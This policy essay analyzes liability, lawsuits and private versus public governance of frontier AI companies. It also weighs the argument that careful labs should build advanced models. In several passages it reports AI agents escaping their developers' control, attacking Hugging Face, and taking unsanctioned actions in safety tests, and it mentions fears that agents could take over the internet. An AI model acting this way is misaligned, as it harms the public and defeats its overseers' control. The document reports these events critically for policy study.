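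The usual alternative to strict liability is negligence, which makes people pay only for harm they cause through carelessness. In a 1990 case about a railroad tank car that leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, Judge Richard Posner reasoned that negligence was enough because the leak seemed to result from carelessness, which the threat of having to pay would deter. Strict liability is more useful when care cannot make an activity safe, because it gives people a reason to do less of it, do it somewhere else or give it up.

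Suppose Fenwick has taken reasonable care and would earn $600 million from releasing a model that still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, or $1 billion in expected damage. Under a negligence rule, Fenwick would owe nothing for that damage, so it would release the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay more than it would earn, so it would wait.

Under strict liability, a company can't use its safeguards to excuse harm it caused, but it still has a reason to maintain them. If Fenwick's safety committee halves the chance of disaster, it also halves what the company should expect to pay. Victims don't have to prove what the committee did wrong, which helps them greatly when the company holds most of the evidence. The company, which chose to take the risk and hoped to profit from it, bears the loss that remains after every precaution.

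### Should AI companies be strictly liable?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. Under negligence, victims generally have to point to a reasonable precaution the company failed to take. But nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI reliably safe, so a company could take every known precaution and still put people in great danger.

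Some objections concern whether section 20 covers AI, because it excludes activities in common usage and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, which makes AI look like a common activity. Driving is the standard example of a dangerous activity in common usage, so drivers usually pay only if they were careless. OpenAI's leaders have compared AI safeguards to seat belts and better roads, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Weil's side has a good reply, which is that the dangerous activity is building the most capable models, and only a few companies do that. Similarly, very few people run nuclear plants, even though millions use their electricity.

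The condition about reasonable care is harder to satisfy. A terrorist who makes a pathogen with an AI model is not taking such care, so a court could find that the model would be safe enough if everyone took reasonable care. Section 20 therefore fits a model that escapes its developer's control better than one that a criminal misuses. It also covers only physical harm, so it would probably not have helped Hugging Face, whose attackers broke into computers.

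A more general objection is that AI companies aren't paid for all the good they do. If researchers use Fenwick's model to cure a disease, most of the benefit goes to patients. A company that pays for all the harm it causes but collects only part of the benefit may hold back models that would help people overall. This is a real drawback, though a government could address it by paying for useful research instead of leaving accident victims uncompensated.

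The most serious difficulty is that a company has too little reason to avoid disasters it could never pay for. Suppose the 1-in-1,000 disaster would cause $20 trillion in damage rather than $1 trillion. The expected damage is now $20 billion, but if Fenwick is worth $1.5 trillion, it can expect to pay at most $1.5 billion, so it would go ahead with a release that earned $2 billion.

Weil proposes to collect the difference after smaller accidents, when the company can afford to pay. A court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses, to reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct could have caused. In this example, the difference is $18.5 billion. If the release also had a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident, punitive damages for that accident would have to average $185 billion. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages,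 but Weil would allow them without either.

If the victims of the smaller accident had lost $50 million, that award would be 3,700 times their losses. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victims' losses would be constitutional. A jury would also need to know the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the right award would be a tenth as large. Weil has identified a real gap in companies' incentives, but courts would struggle to fill it this way.

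Strict liability still seems the best rule for compensating people physically harmed by a model that its developer could not control. If good safeguards were a full defense, victims would bear the loss whenever those safeguards failed, which is likely while nobody knows what safeguards are sufficient. Treating good safeguards as a mitigating factor is reasonable for fines, because a court that punishes a company should consider how it behaved.

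### The pending cases

Most current actions against AI companies rely on older laws about business practices and public nuisance rather than section 20. They also don't depend on a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, which only shareholders can enforce.

California's investigation of the Hugging Face attack has become a lawsuit. In October 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta demanded information from OpenAI and spoke of developers' "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks by their models, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that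 OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

Safeguards matter in California's suit against OpenAI because the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Better safeguards would reduce that harm. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalty would be only $400,000, but the court could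 count many more if it treated each misled customer as a separate violation. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. In a criminal case, which of the two happened could determine the size of the fine. A company could still get credit for a good compliance program if its on-call staff missed a warning, but usually not if its senior managers deliberately ignored it. OpenAI would also struggle to use the exception for companies that catch their own crimes, because it says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

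OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Courts have long been skeptical of this kind of argument. In a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, the court held the owner liable for not having working radios on board, although most other tugs lacked them too. The argument could even help plaintiffs in a strict liability case, because if every careful lab loses control of its agents, the danger probably remains even when companies take reasonable care.

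Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on November 12 to stop them from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) uses warnings from the companies' executives to argue that the companies know how dangerous their work is. It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI accident. Weil has suggested requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance, but if Anthropic is right, they might not be able to get it for the worst accidents.

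The groups can sue before a catastrophe happens because they are asking for a court order rather than compensation. But private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, so they have a fair chance of meeting this requirement. Persuading a judge to freeze the work of five companies will be much harder.

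Athrappully reports that the suit also relies on a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. A company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

On October 14 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, served OpenAI and Anthropic with legal demands for documents about their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The agency has not accused either company of anything. If a company had misled consumers about its oversight, those documents could become evidence of deception.

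### Mission and governance in court

OpenAI has cited its mission and nonprofit control to defend its corporate structure. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) emphasized that its nonprofit would stay in control. In its response to Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) said that becoming a public benefit corporation would help it raise money and hire people "in service of the mission." Both disputes were about who should control the company, not whether it should pay for harm.

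When plaintiffs have accused OpenAI of endangering people, its reported replies have relied on arguments other than its governance. It told the press that the problem affects the whole industry. In a Hawaii case, it argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff's opinion piece in Today Headline. A company has good reason to be careful about citing its governance in such a case. If OpenAI claimed that its safety committee supervised the tests, the plaintiffs could ask for the committee's records and question its members under oath.

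Plaintiffs have been more willing to cite the mission. In 2023, a proposed class action accused OpenAI of abandoning its original principles when it restructured for profit (Courthouse News, *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*). In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over harm to ChatGPT users. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's founding promise to be free from the need to make money with its later removal of the profit caps. It also quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" as part of an allegedly misleading marketing campaign.

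Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September the state, evidently not satisfied with OpenAI's own safety committee, asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

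A company's governance body can also become a defendant. Florida says its courts have authority over the OpenAI Foundation partly because the Foundation sets the organization's safety mission and oversees its companies. California and the advocacy groups have also sued the Foundation, but the groups did not sue Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They may have left the Trust out because it cannot halt a release itself, whereas the Foundation's committee can, and plaintiffs can ask why it didn't.

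## Can good governance substitute for restraint?

Fenwick Labs, whose model helped someone make a pathogen, could have prevented the deaths by not building the model. Companies like Fenwick usually answer that somebody less careful would have built it anyway. If dangerous AI will be built whatever any one company does, the world may be better off if a company with a public mission builds it first.

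This argument is older than Anthropic. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that AI almost certainly couldn't be stopped, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They then helped found OpenAI. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that Anthropic's founders, who later left OpenAI, also believed that leading on safety required building advanced models, because researchers could learn only so much from theory.

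Dario Amodei gave a more careful version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argued that a successful and careful company can pull its rivals toward better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top," and so make AI less dangerous than if the company did not exist. He denied that Anthropic was rushing to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI.

### What the argument assumes

Amodei's argument holds only if rivals would build dangerous AI without Anthropic. The best evidence that they would comes from China. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November 2026, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But followers move faster when they have a leader to copy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei himself wants to stop unauthorized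 distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one. To the extent that rivals depend on distillation, American companies are helping to make those rivals' progress look inevitable.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects altogether the claim that dangerous AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. Someone who accepts the claim can still care a great deal about when dangerous AI is built. If it arrives in 2038 rather than 2028, researchers have ten more years to learn how to control it.

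The careful company must also be safer in practice, and good intentions don't guarantee that. According to Freedom Bunker, in late July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models over 122 test runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. A more capable model may find more ways to misbehave, and these tests measured only one kind of danger. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that Anthropic is safer.

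Finally, the company must avoid making its rivals race harder, and must be willing to stop when it can't make a model safe. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop." Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei doesn't explain how he would discover this or why he would then stop. Anthropic has also withdrawn its earlier promise to pause, which gives outsiders another reason to doubt that it would stop.

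### How much safer must the rivals become?

Suppose the rivals alone would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful company then enters and adds an independent 2% risk. The world avoids catastrophe only if neither the rivals nor the new company causes one.

Let *r* be the rivals' risk if the company stays out, *s* their risk if it enters, and *e* the company's own risk. Entry lowers the total risk only if

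(1 − *s*)(1 − *e*) > 1 − *r*, which means *s* < (*r* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

With *r* at 10% and *e* at 2%, the limit is 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8.2%, so the company must cut its rivals' risk by almost a fifth just to offset its own.

| The company's own risk | The rivals' risk must fall from 10% to below | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 2% | 8.2% | 18% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 47% |
| 10% | 0% | Impossible |

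Being five times safer than the rest of the industry is therefore not enough, because the company adds its 2% to the existing danger. Replacing a competitor helps only slightly. If five equally dangerous rivals make up the 10%, each contributes about 2.1%. If the new company drove one of them out of business, the total would fall from 10% before it entered to 9.9% with it included.

The 2% figure may depend on the company being willing to stop when its tests go badly. If its risk would otherwise be 6%, and outsiders think it equally likely to stop or carry on, they should use the average, 4%. The rivals' risk would then have to fall below 6.25%.

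The assumption of independence somewhat overstates the risk the company adds. If the same undiscovered flaw would cause a disaster at every laboratory, one more laboratory adds less than 2%. But the calculation leaves out any effect the company has on the speed of the race, which could matter more than its own accidents.

### Do careful companies calm a race?

Amodei's best evidence comes from hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that some candidates name a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts talent.

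There is also public evidence of imitation. Eleven companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic published its first. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how Amodei offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman soon made the same commitment for OpenAI. But these practices are a small sacrifice compared with a long delay, so they don't show that rivals would follow Anthropic in giving up a profitable model.

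Amodei concedes that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety, and drawing others into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards fall far short of what safety requires.

The market rewards speed. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In September, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The timing suggests that the companies watch each other closely, though it doesn't prove that one release caused the other, because companies prepare launches long in advance. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October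 and November 18, while Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model.

Anthropic could make its rivals more careful, as it claims, and still make the world more dangerous. Suppose its example would cut their risk from 10% to 7.5%, but the added competition raises it to 8.5%. With Anthropic's own 2%, the combined risk is 10.3%, slightly above the original 10%. Nobody has measured either effect. Better evidence would show whether rivals tested their models for longer after Anthropic delayed one, and whether they raised more money or cut their testing after Anthropic took the lead. Without that evidence, imitation shows that Anthropic influences its rivals but not that its overall influence is good.

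### If I don't, someone worse will

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the moral side of this argument in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a teaching summary of his paper, gives the example of a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. You might think it would be better if nobody did this work, but that someone else will take the job if you refuse. Glover judged acts by their consequences, so he accepted that taking the job isn't wrong if it changes nothing. But he thought people decide too easily that what they do makes no difference.

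One mistake is what Glover called a size illusion, which is dismissing a benefit because it is small relative to the whole problem. A donation won't end a famine, but it may save somebody's life. Similarly, if five AI companies each carry an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, their total risk is 9.6%, and it falls to 7.8% if one quits. If a catastrophe would kill 80 million people, quitting would save about 1.5 million lives on average, even though most of the danger would remain.

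People also overlook harms that are spread thinly. Glover imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. Every bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers all go hungry. Glover argued that each bandit has done as much harm as if he had stolen one villager's lunch. If competition among five AI companies deprives the world of a year of safety research, each company has likewise taken about ten weeks, even if no one can detect the effect of its own launches.

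Small acts can also set off larger changes, in a process Glover called a spiral. For example, a political party that loses votes looks hopeless and so loses more. One company's withdrawal might make it easier for employees elsewhere to leave, or persuade legislators that the danger is real. Alberto writes that safety concerns went mainstream after one researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic. A whole company's withdrawal could have a much larger effect.

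Anthropic is in a particularly weak position to argue that its absence would change little, because it justifies its existence by claiming to make a large difference. A company with enough influence to make its rivals safer probably also has enough to speed up their AI development.

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, objected to judging such choices by their results alone. In one of his examples, a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them. In another, a chemist named George, who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job making them and learns that a more zealous scientist will take it if he refuses. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot but George should turn down the job. He argued that we have a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, and that a theory undermines George's integrity if it requires him to abandon his deepest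 convictions whenever someone else would do worse.

AI companies are rarely in Jim's position, though they would like to be. Jim knows what the captain will do, the villagers want him to accept the offer, he gains nothing by it, and his shot doesn't make the captain more dangerous. An AI company has to guess what its rivals will do, has not asked the people it endangers, and stands to earn billions of dollars.

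The presence of a more reckless rival can justify a careful company in building a dangerous model if the company actually takes the rival's place, lowers the total risk to the people exposed, and has no safer way to do so. If the company reasonably but wrongly believed it met these conditions, its decision is excusable but not justified. But if both companies build their models, one hasn't replaced the other, so the rival's recklessness neither justifies nor excuses the careful company's decision.

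Glover also considered what would happen if everyone accepted the argument. People would use it to rationalize terrible behavior, so someone who thought it sound might want to keep it secret. AI companies make the argument in public, and almost any of them can name a competitor it considers worse. That is a good reason to demand evidence from a company before accepting the argument from it.

### What Anthropic says about slowing down

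Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He had become convinced that the industry needed to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the risks of stronger models from the weak ones available then.

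The plan has three steps: embedded evaluators at each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first on its own. Embedded evaluators come from outside organizations, such as the testing group METR, but have access similar to that of employees. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

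Evaluators can reveal that a company is breaking its promises, but they don't slow it down, and they depend on the company for information. In November METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz says the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

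Anthropic made several statements in 2026 about how far it would slow down without its rivals.

| Date | Statement or action | Slowing down alone |
|---|---|---|
| June | A pause by one laboratory "accomplishes much less" than a joint one | Possible, but of limited use |
| September 12 | The industry must slow down, though "pacing does not mean halting" | No specific delay promised |
| October 26 | The prospectus describes Anthropic's plans and risks to investors | Ruled out, on Mowshowitz's reading |
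| November 19 | Anthropic will take "as long as is necessary" over training and release | Promised, with no exception for competition |
| November 30 | Anthropic delays its next model and limits the use of new ones | Done, for a matter of weeks |

According to the June statement, quoted in Dawn, a pause by one company would change who was in the lead without starting the wider discussion that the world needs. Amodei made no such qualification on listing day. Hindustan Times quoted his promise that Anthropic would wait until it was confident its systems were safe and "will remain under human control."

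The November measures were more specific. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress. It also paused general releases of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Staff must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, except in safety work. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own delay is roughly a fifth of the one he proposes.

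Anthropic regards all these statements as consistent. Dianne Penn, who manages its research products, told CNBC that the company had called for "pacing, not pausing." In its view, it will take the time each model needs but won't stop altogether while others continue. It can bear short delays alone, and it wants governments to impose longer ones on everyone.

Mowshowitz is more skeptical. He reads the prospectus as saying that, beyond the evaluators, any slowdown has to be industry-wide. He also says the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this has a strong reason to decide that its models are safe enough.

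His reading of the prospectus now seems a little too strong, because Anthropic did delay a model without its rivals. The prospectus had disclosed a training delay of more than a month, which Anthropic said was to protect the model from theft. But six weeks is not a severe test. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Some critics suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and called the delay restraint. Internal records could settle this by showing whether the model was ready for training in November.

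The statements will conflict if making a model safe takes longer than Anthropic's lead over its rivals lasts. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and needs a year to make a model safe. Amodei's listing-day promise requires it to wait the full year, but by the June statement's reasoning, waiting would only give the lead to someone else.

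Amodei's possible answer is that a company can still influence its rivals from behind, though less powerfully. If he believes that, he can let Anthropic wait. But the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company has also remarked that "you can't do safety from second place." If its leaders think that, they will find the listing-day promise very hard to keep.

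### Critics who would have the companies stop

Some critics think that no amount of care makes it acceptable to build these systems. Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. Just before the listing, several prominent safety advocates, including Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, accused Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety to gain commercial and political power. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile account of their statement, objects that stopping would hand the future to China.

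The writer Scott Alexander supports a worldwide pause but opposes telling careful companies to stop on their own. Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* summarizes his view that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen. If it doesn't, and the most safety-conscious people have already left, the remaining companies will be less able to make AI safe. Mowshowitz replies that a company helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that if it does stop, it should tell others to do the same.

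They disagree partly about how likely one company's exit is to cause a wider halt. In the earlier example, suppose a public exit had a 10% chance of starting a general halt that cut the risk from 10% to 1%. Exiting would then leave an average risk of 9.1%, and staying would be better only if it brought the rivals' risk below about 7.2%. A company that compares building only with leaving quietly therefore overestimates the benefit of building.

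The critics are right that stopping is easier to verify than caution, but delays can still be useful. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues during its training delay. If even a few of them would have let someone steal a dangerous model, the delay made the public safer.

### What governance can do for restraint

Good governance would substitute for restraint if a company with good trustees could build at full speed and still leave the world safer than if it stayed out. The calculation shows how much safer such a company would have to make its rivals, and no AI company has shown that it has that much effect.

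A more modest view is that governance complements restraint. Good directors can make each release less dangerous by insisting on better tests and safeguards, but the company still holds back models it can't make safe. On this view, good governance doesn't justify releasing a model that fails its tests.

Governance can also make restraint possible. Because the founders control Anthropic's shareholder votes, investors who dislike a delay can't replace its management. Investors may not always object to delays. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on November 30, the day Amodei announced the delays, though one morning's price is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year's delay.

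Voting control doesn't exempt Anthropic from paying its bills. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic has committed since late 2025 to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, regardless of how its business performs. That is about six years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Contracts of this size may commit Anthropic to keep releasing models.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Its trustees could hold it to that promise by asking for a say in its largest contracts. Before the company signed one, they would want to know whether it could still pay its suppliers after a year without a new frontier model.

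## Can private mission governance take the place of public regulation?

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee have no power over other companies, such as Google and Meta. Only governments can make every company wait. Defenders of private governance reply that governments are slow, know less than the companies they regulate, and have no authority outside their borders.

Private governance has some advantages over public regulation. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, more than two years before California's law on catastrophic AI risks took effect. The commission that investigated BP's 2010 oil spill accepted that a government body could never match the industry's operational knowledge, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. A company's safeguards can also protect people in every country where it sells its model.

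These advantages help with writing good rules and spotting problems, but not with a company that refuses to adopt rules or drops them when competitors are less careful, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A board that can adopt a safeguard in a week can also repeal it in a week.

### Who authorized the trustees?

Ben Bernanke, one of Anthropic's trustees, previously held another unelected job with great power over strangers: as chair of the Federal Reserve, he helped set interest rates. But Congress had created the Fed and defined its goals, the president had nominated him, and the Senate had confirmed him. He testified before Congress, which could have changed the law if it disliked the results. Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, so nobody outside the company had to approve his appointment as a trustee.

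Expertise doesn't fill this gap. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls it a fallacy to conclude that someone should be in charge because she knows best. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but she still needs the patient's consent.

Trustees can reply that they restrain a company rather than govern the public. That is a good reply when they stop a launch, since no company needs a public mandate to keep a dangerous model to itself. But when they allow a launch, they help accept a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it, so the reply is weak.

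Public regulation only partly solves this problem. A farmer in Malawi cannot vote for the California legislature either, and governments have exposed foreigners to fallout from nuclear tests without their consent. But some of the people at risk can vote in legislative elections, and they can vote out legislators who accept too much danger.

### Regulating yourself to avoid a law

Private governance could also make regulation less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models pre-emption, in which companies restrain themselves so that people will not demand stricter rules. In the model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to pay for a political campaign, which the companies would lobby against. The companies then decide how much to produce.

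Because campaigns are expensive, consumers will accept less than they could win by fighting. Suppose a campaign would cost the public $3 billion and win safety rules worth $10 billion to it, for a net gain of $7 billion. Voluntary measures worth slightly more than $7 billion would persuade the public to stay out of politics. If the campaign cost $11 billion, nobody would start one, and the companies would not need to do anything. If it cost almost nothing, the companies would have to offer nearly everything the law would require, and they might prefer to fight. (In the full model, voluntary cuts also affect what a campaign would win.)

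Maxwell and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, pre-empting regulation leaves both sides better off than a political fight would, because both save the cost of lobbying. This can hold even if pollution ends up further from the ideal level. They also find some evidence that the threat of regulation reduces pollution. American releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although the government did not regulate them at the time, and states with more members of conservation groups had lower releases.

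The favorable result assumes that the voluntary measures are binding, which is often untrue of AI companies. A board can rewrite a safety policy more easily than a factory can undo the installation of cleaner machinery. If the public gives up its campaign in return for a promise worth $7.1 billion, and the companies have an even chance of revoking the promise at once, it has accepted $3.55 billion on average instead of $7 billion. The model also assumes that the people harmed can campaign, but most of the people an AI catastrophe might kill live outside the company's home country.

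In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary action by companies reduces support for laws. They ran experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants first said how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary step companies might take, and answered again.

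The researchers varied how much recycled material companies would use in their plastic containers (70% or 30%) and how many companies in the industry would join (all or half). Even modest programs reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company joined.

In simulations that Malhotra (2019) describes, the side favoring regulation prevailed in 68% of cases without voluntary action. That fell to 4% when the whole industry made a deep commitment and to 16% when it made a shallow one, so the shallow commitment produced about four-fifths of the deep one's reduction. He concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may work, and that outside auditors should tell the public what companies are doing.

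These experiments were about the environment, and they measured support for a law, not whether it would pass. In a real campaign, critics would have months to explain how little a shallow promise requires. Voluntary action can also draw attention to a problem and convince people that it needs a law. Still, the findings suggest that one company's mission lock is unlikely to prevent regulation by itself. A weak commitment signed by all the leading companies is a greater threat to regulation.

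Pre-emption may also delay a law rather than prevent it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study of activism and self-regulation, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A two-year delay does limited harm for most kinds of pollution, but AI companies might release several generations of models in that time. Self-regulation also carries a risk for companies. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) shows that regulators may demand more from a company that has revealed it can do better.

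### Two industries that policed themselves

Chemical companies and nuclear power companies both started regulating themselves after a disaster, with very different results.

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to adopt. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices but required no specific cuts in pollution. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress.

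King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1990 to 1996. Members started out dirtier than others in the same line of business and did not improve faster. In some analyses they improved more slowly. That difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared companies with themselves before and after joining or leaving, but this was a weak test because few companies had changed status.

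In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies that join a self-regulation program may differ from those that don't, so they predicted membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants. For example, a strict rule in New Jersey might lower a company's cost of joining without directly changing its plant in Louisiana. They found no reduction in pollution relative to output, which they measured roughly by number of employees. In several analyses, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7–9%, about the same amount by which a typical plant reduced it in a year.

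Nuclear power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. All American utilities with a nuclear plant belong to it, and its inspectors visit every plant. Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) reports that Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the standard account of how self-regulation transformed the industry's safety.

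| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks on members? | Members assess themselves | INPO's staff and experts from other companies |
| What happens to a bad performer? | Other members offer help or embarrass it; none had been expelled when King and Lenox wrote | Pressure on its board, higher insurance costs, and sometimes a shutdown |
| Who stands behind the program? | Ordinary environmental regulators, with no role in enforcing it | The NRC, which can close a plant |

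INPO did not have all this authority at first. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research organization, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and senior executives responded by strengthening it. INPO's reports are confidential, but King and Lenox note that it has twice shown its assessment to the NRC. In one case, the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. A company that ignores INPO knows that a regulator with legal power may intervene.

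The nuclear industry also had unusual reasons to cooperate. Taylor and Wolak (2012) point out in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that one serious accident could lead governments to close every nuclear plant, because there are other ways to make electricity. Regulators also controlled what many plants could charge, so owners had little to gain from taking extra risks. Banks had neither incentive, because governments considered the financial sector too important to shut down and a bank could keep the profits from a successful gamble.

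AI companies look more like banks than utilities. The attack on Hugging Face did not stop Anthropic from raising a record sum a few months later, and a company that wins the AI race could earn far more than any utility.

The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure. Because every utility joined, researchers have no non-members to compare with members. American nuclear plants produced under 50% of their capacity in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010, but Taylor and Wolak describe a steady rise that began before INPO existed. Two layers of oversight also failed to prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. NRC inspectors prepared an order to close it in 2001, but senior officials held off, partly to protect the owner's profits, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. Workers later found that corrosion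 had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel.

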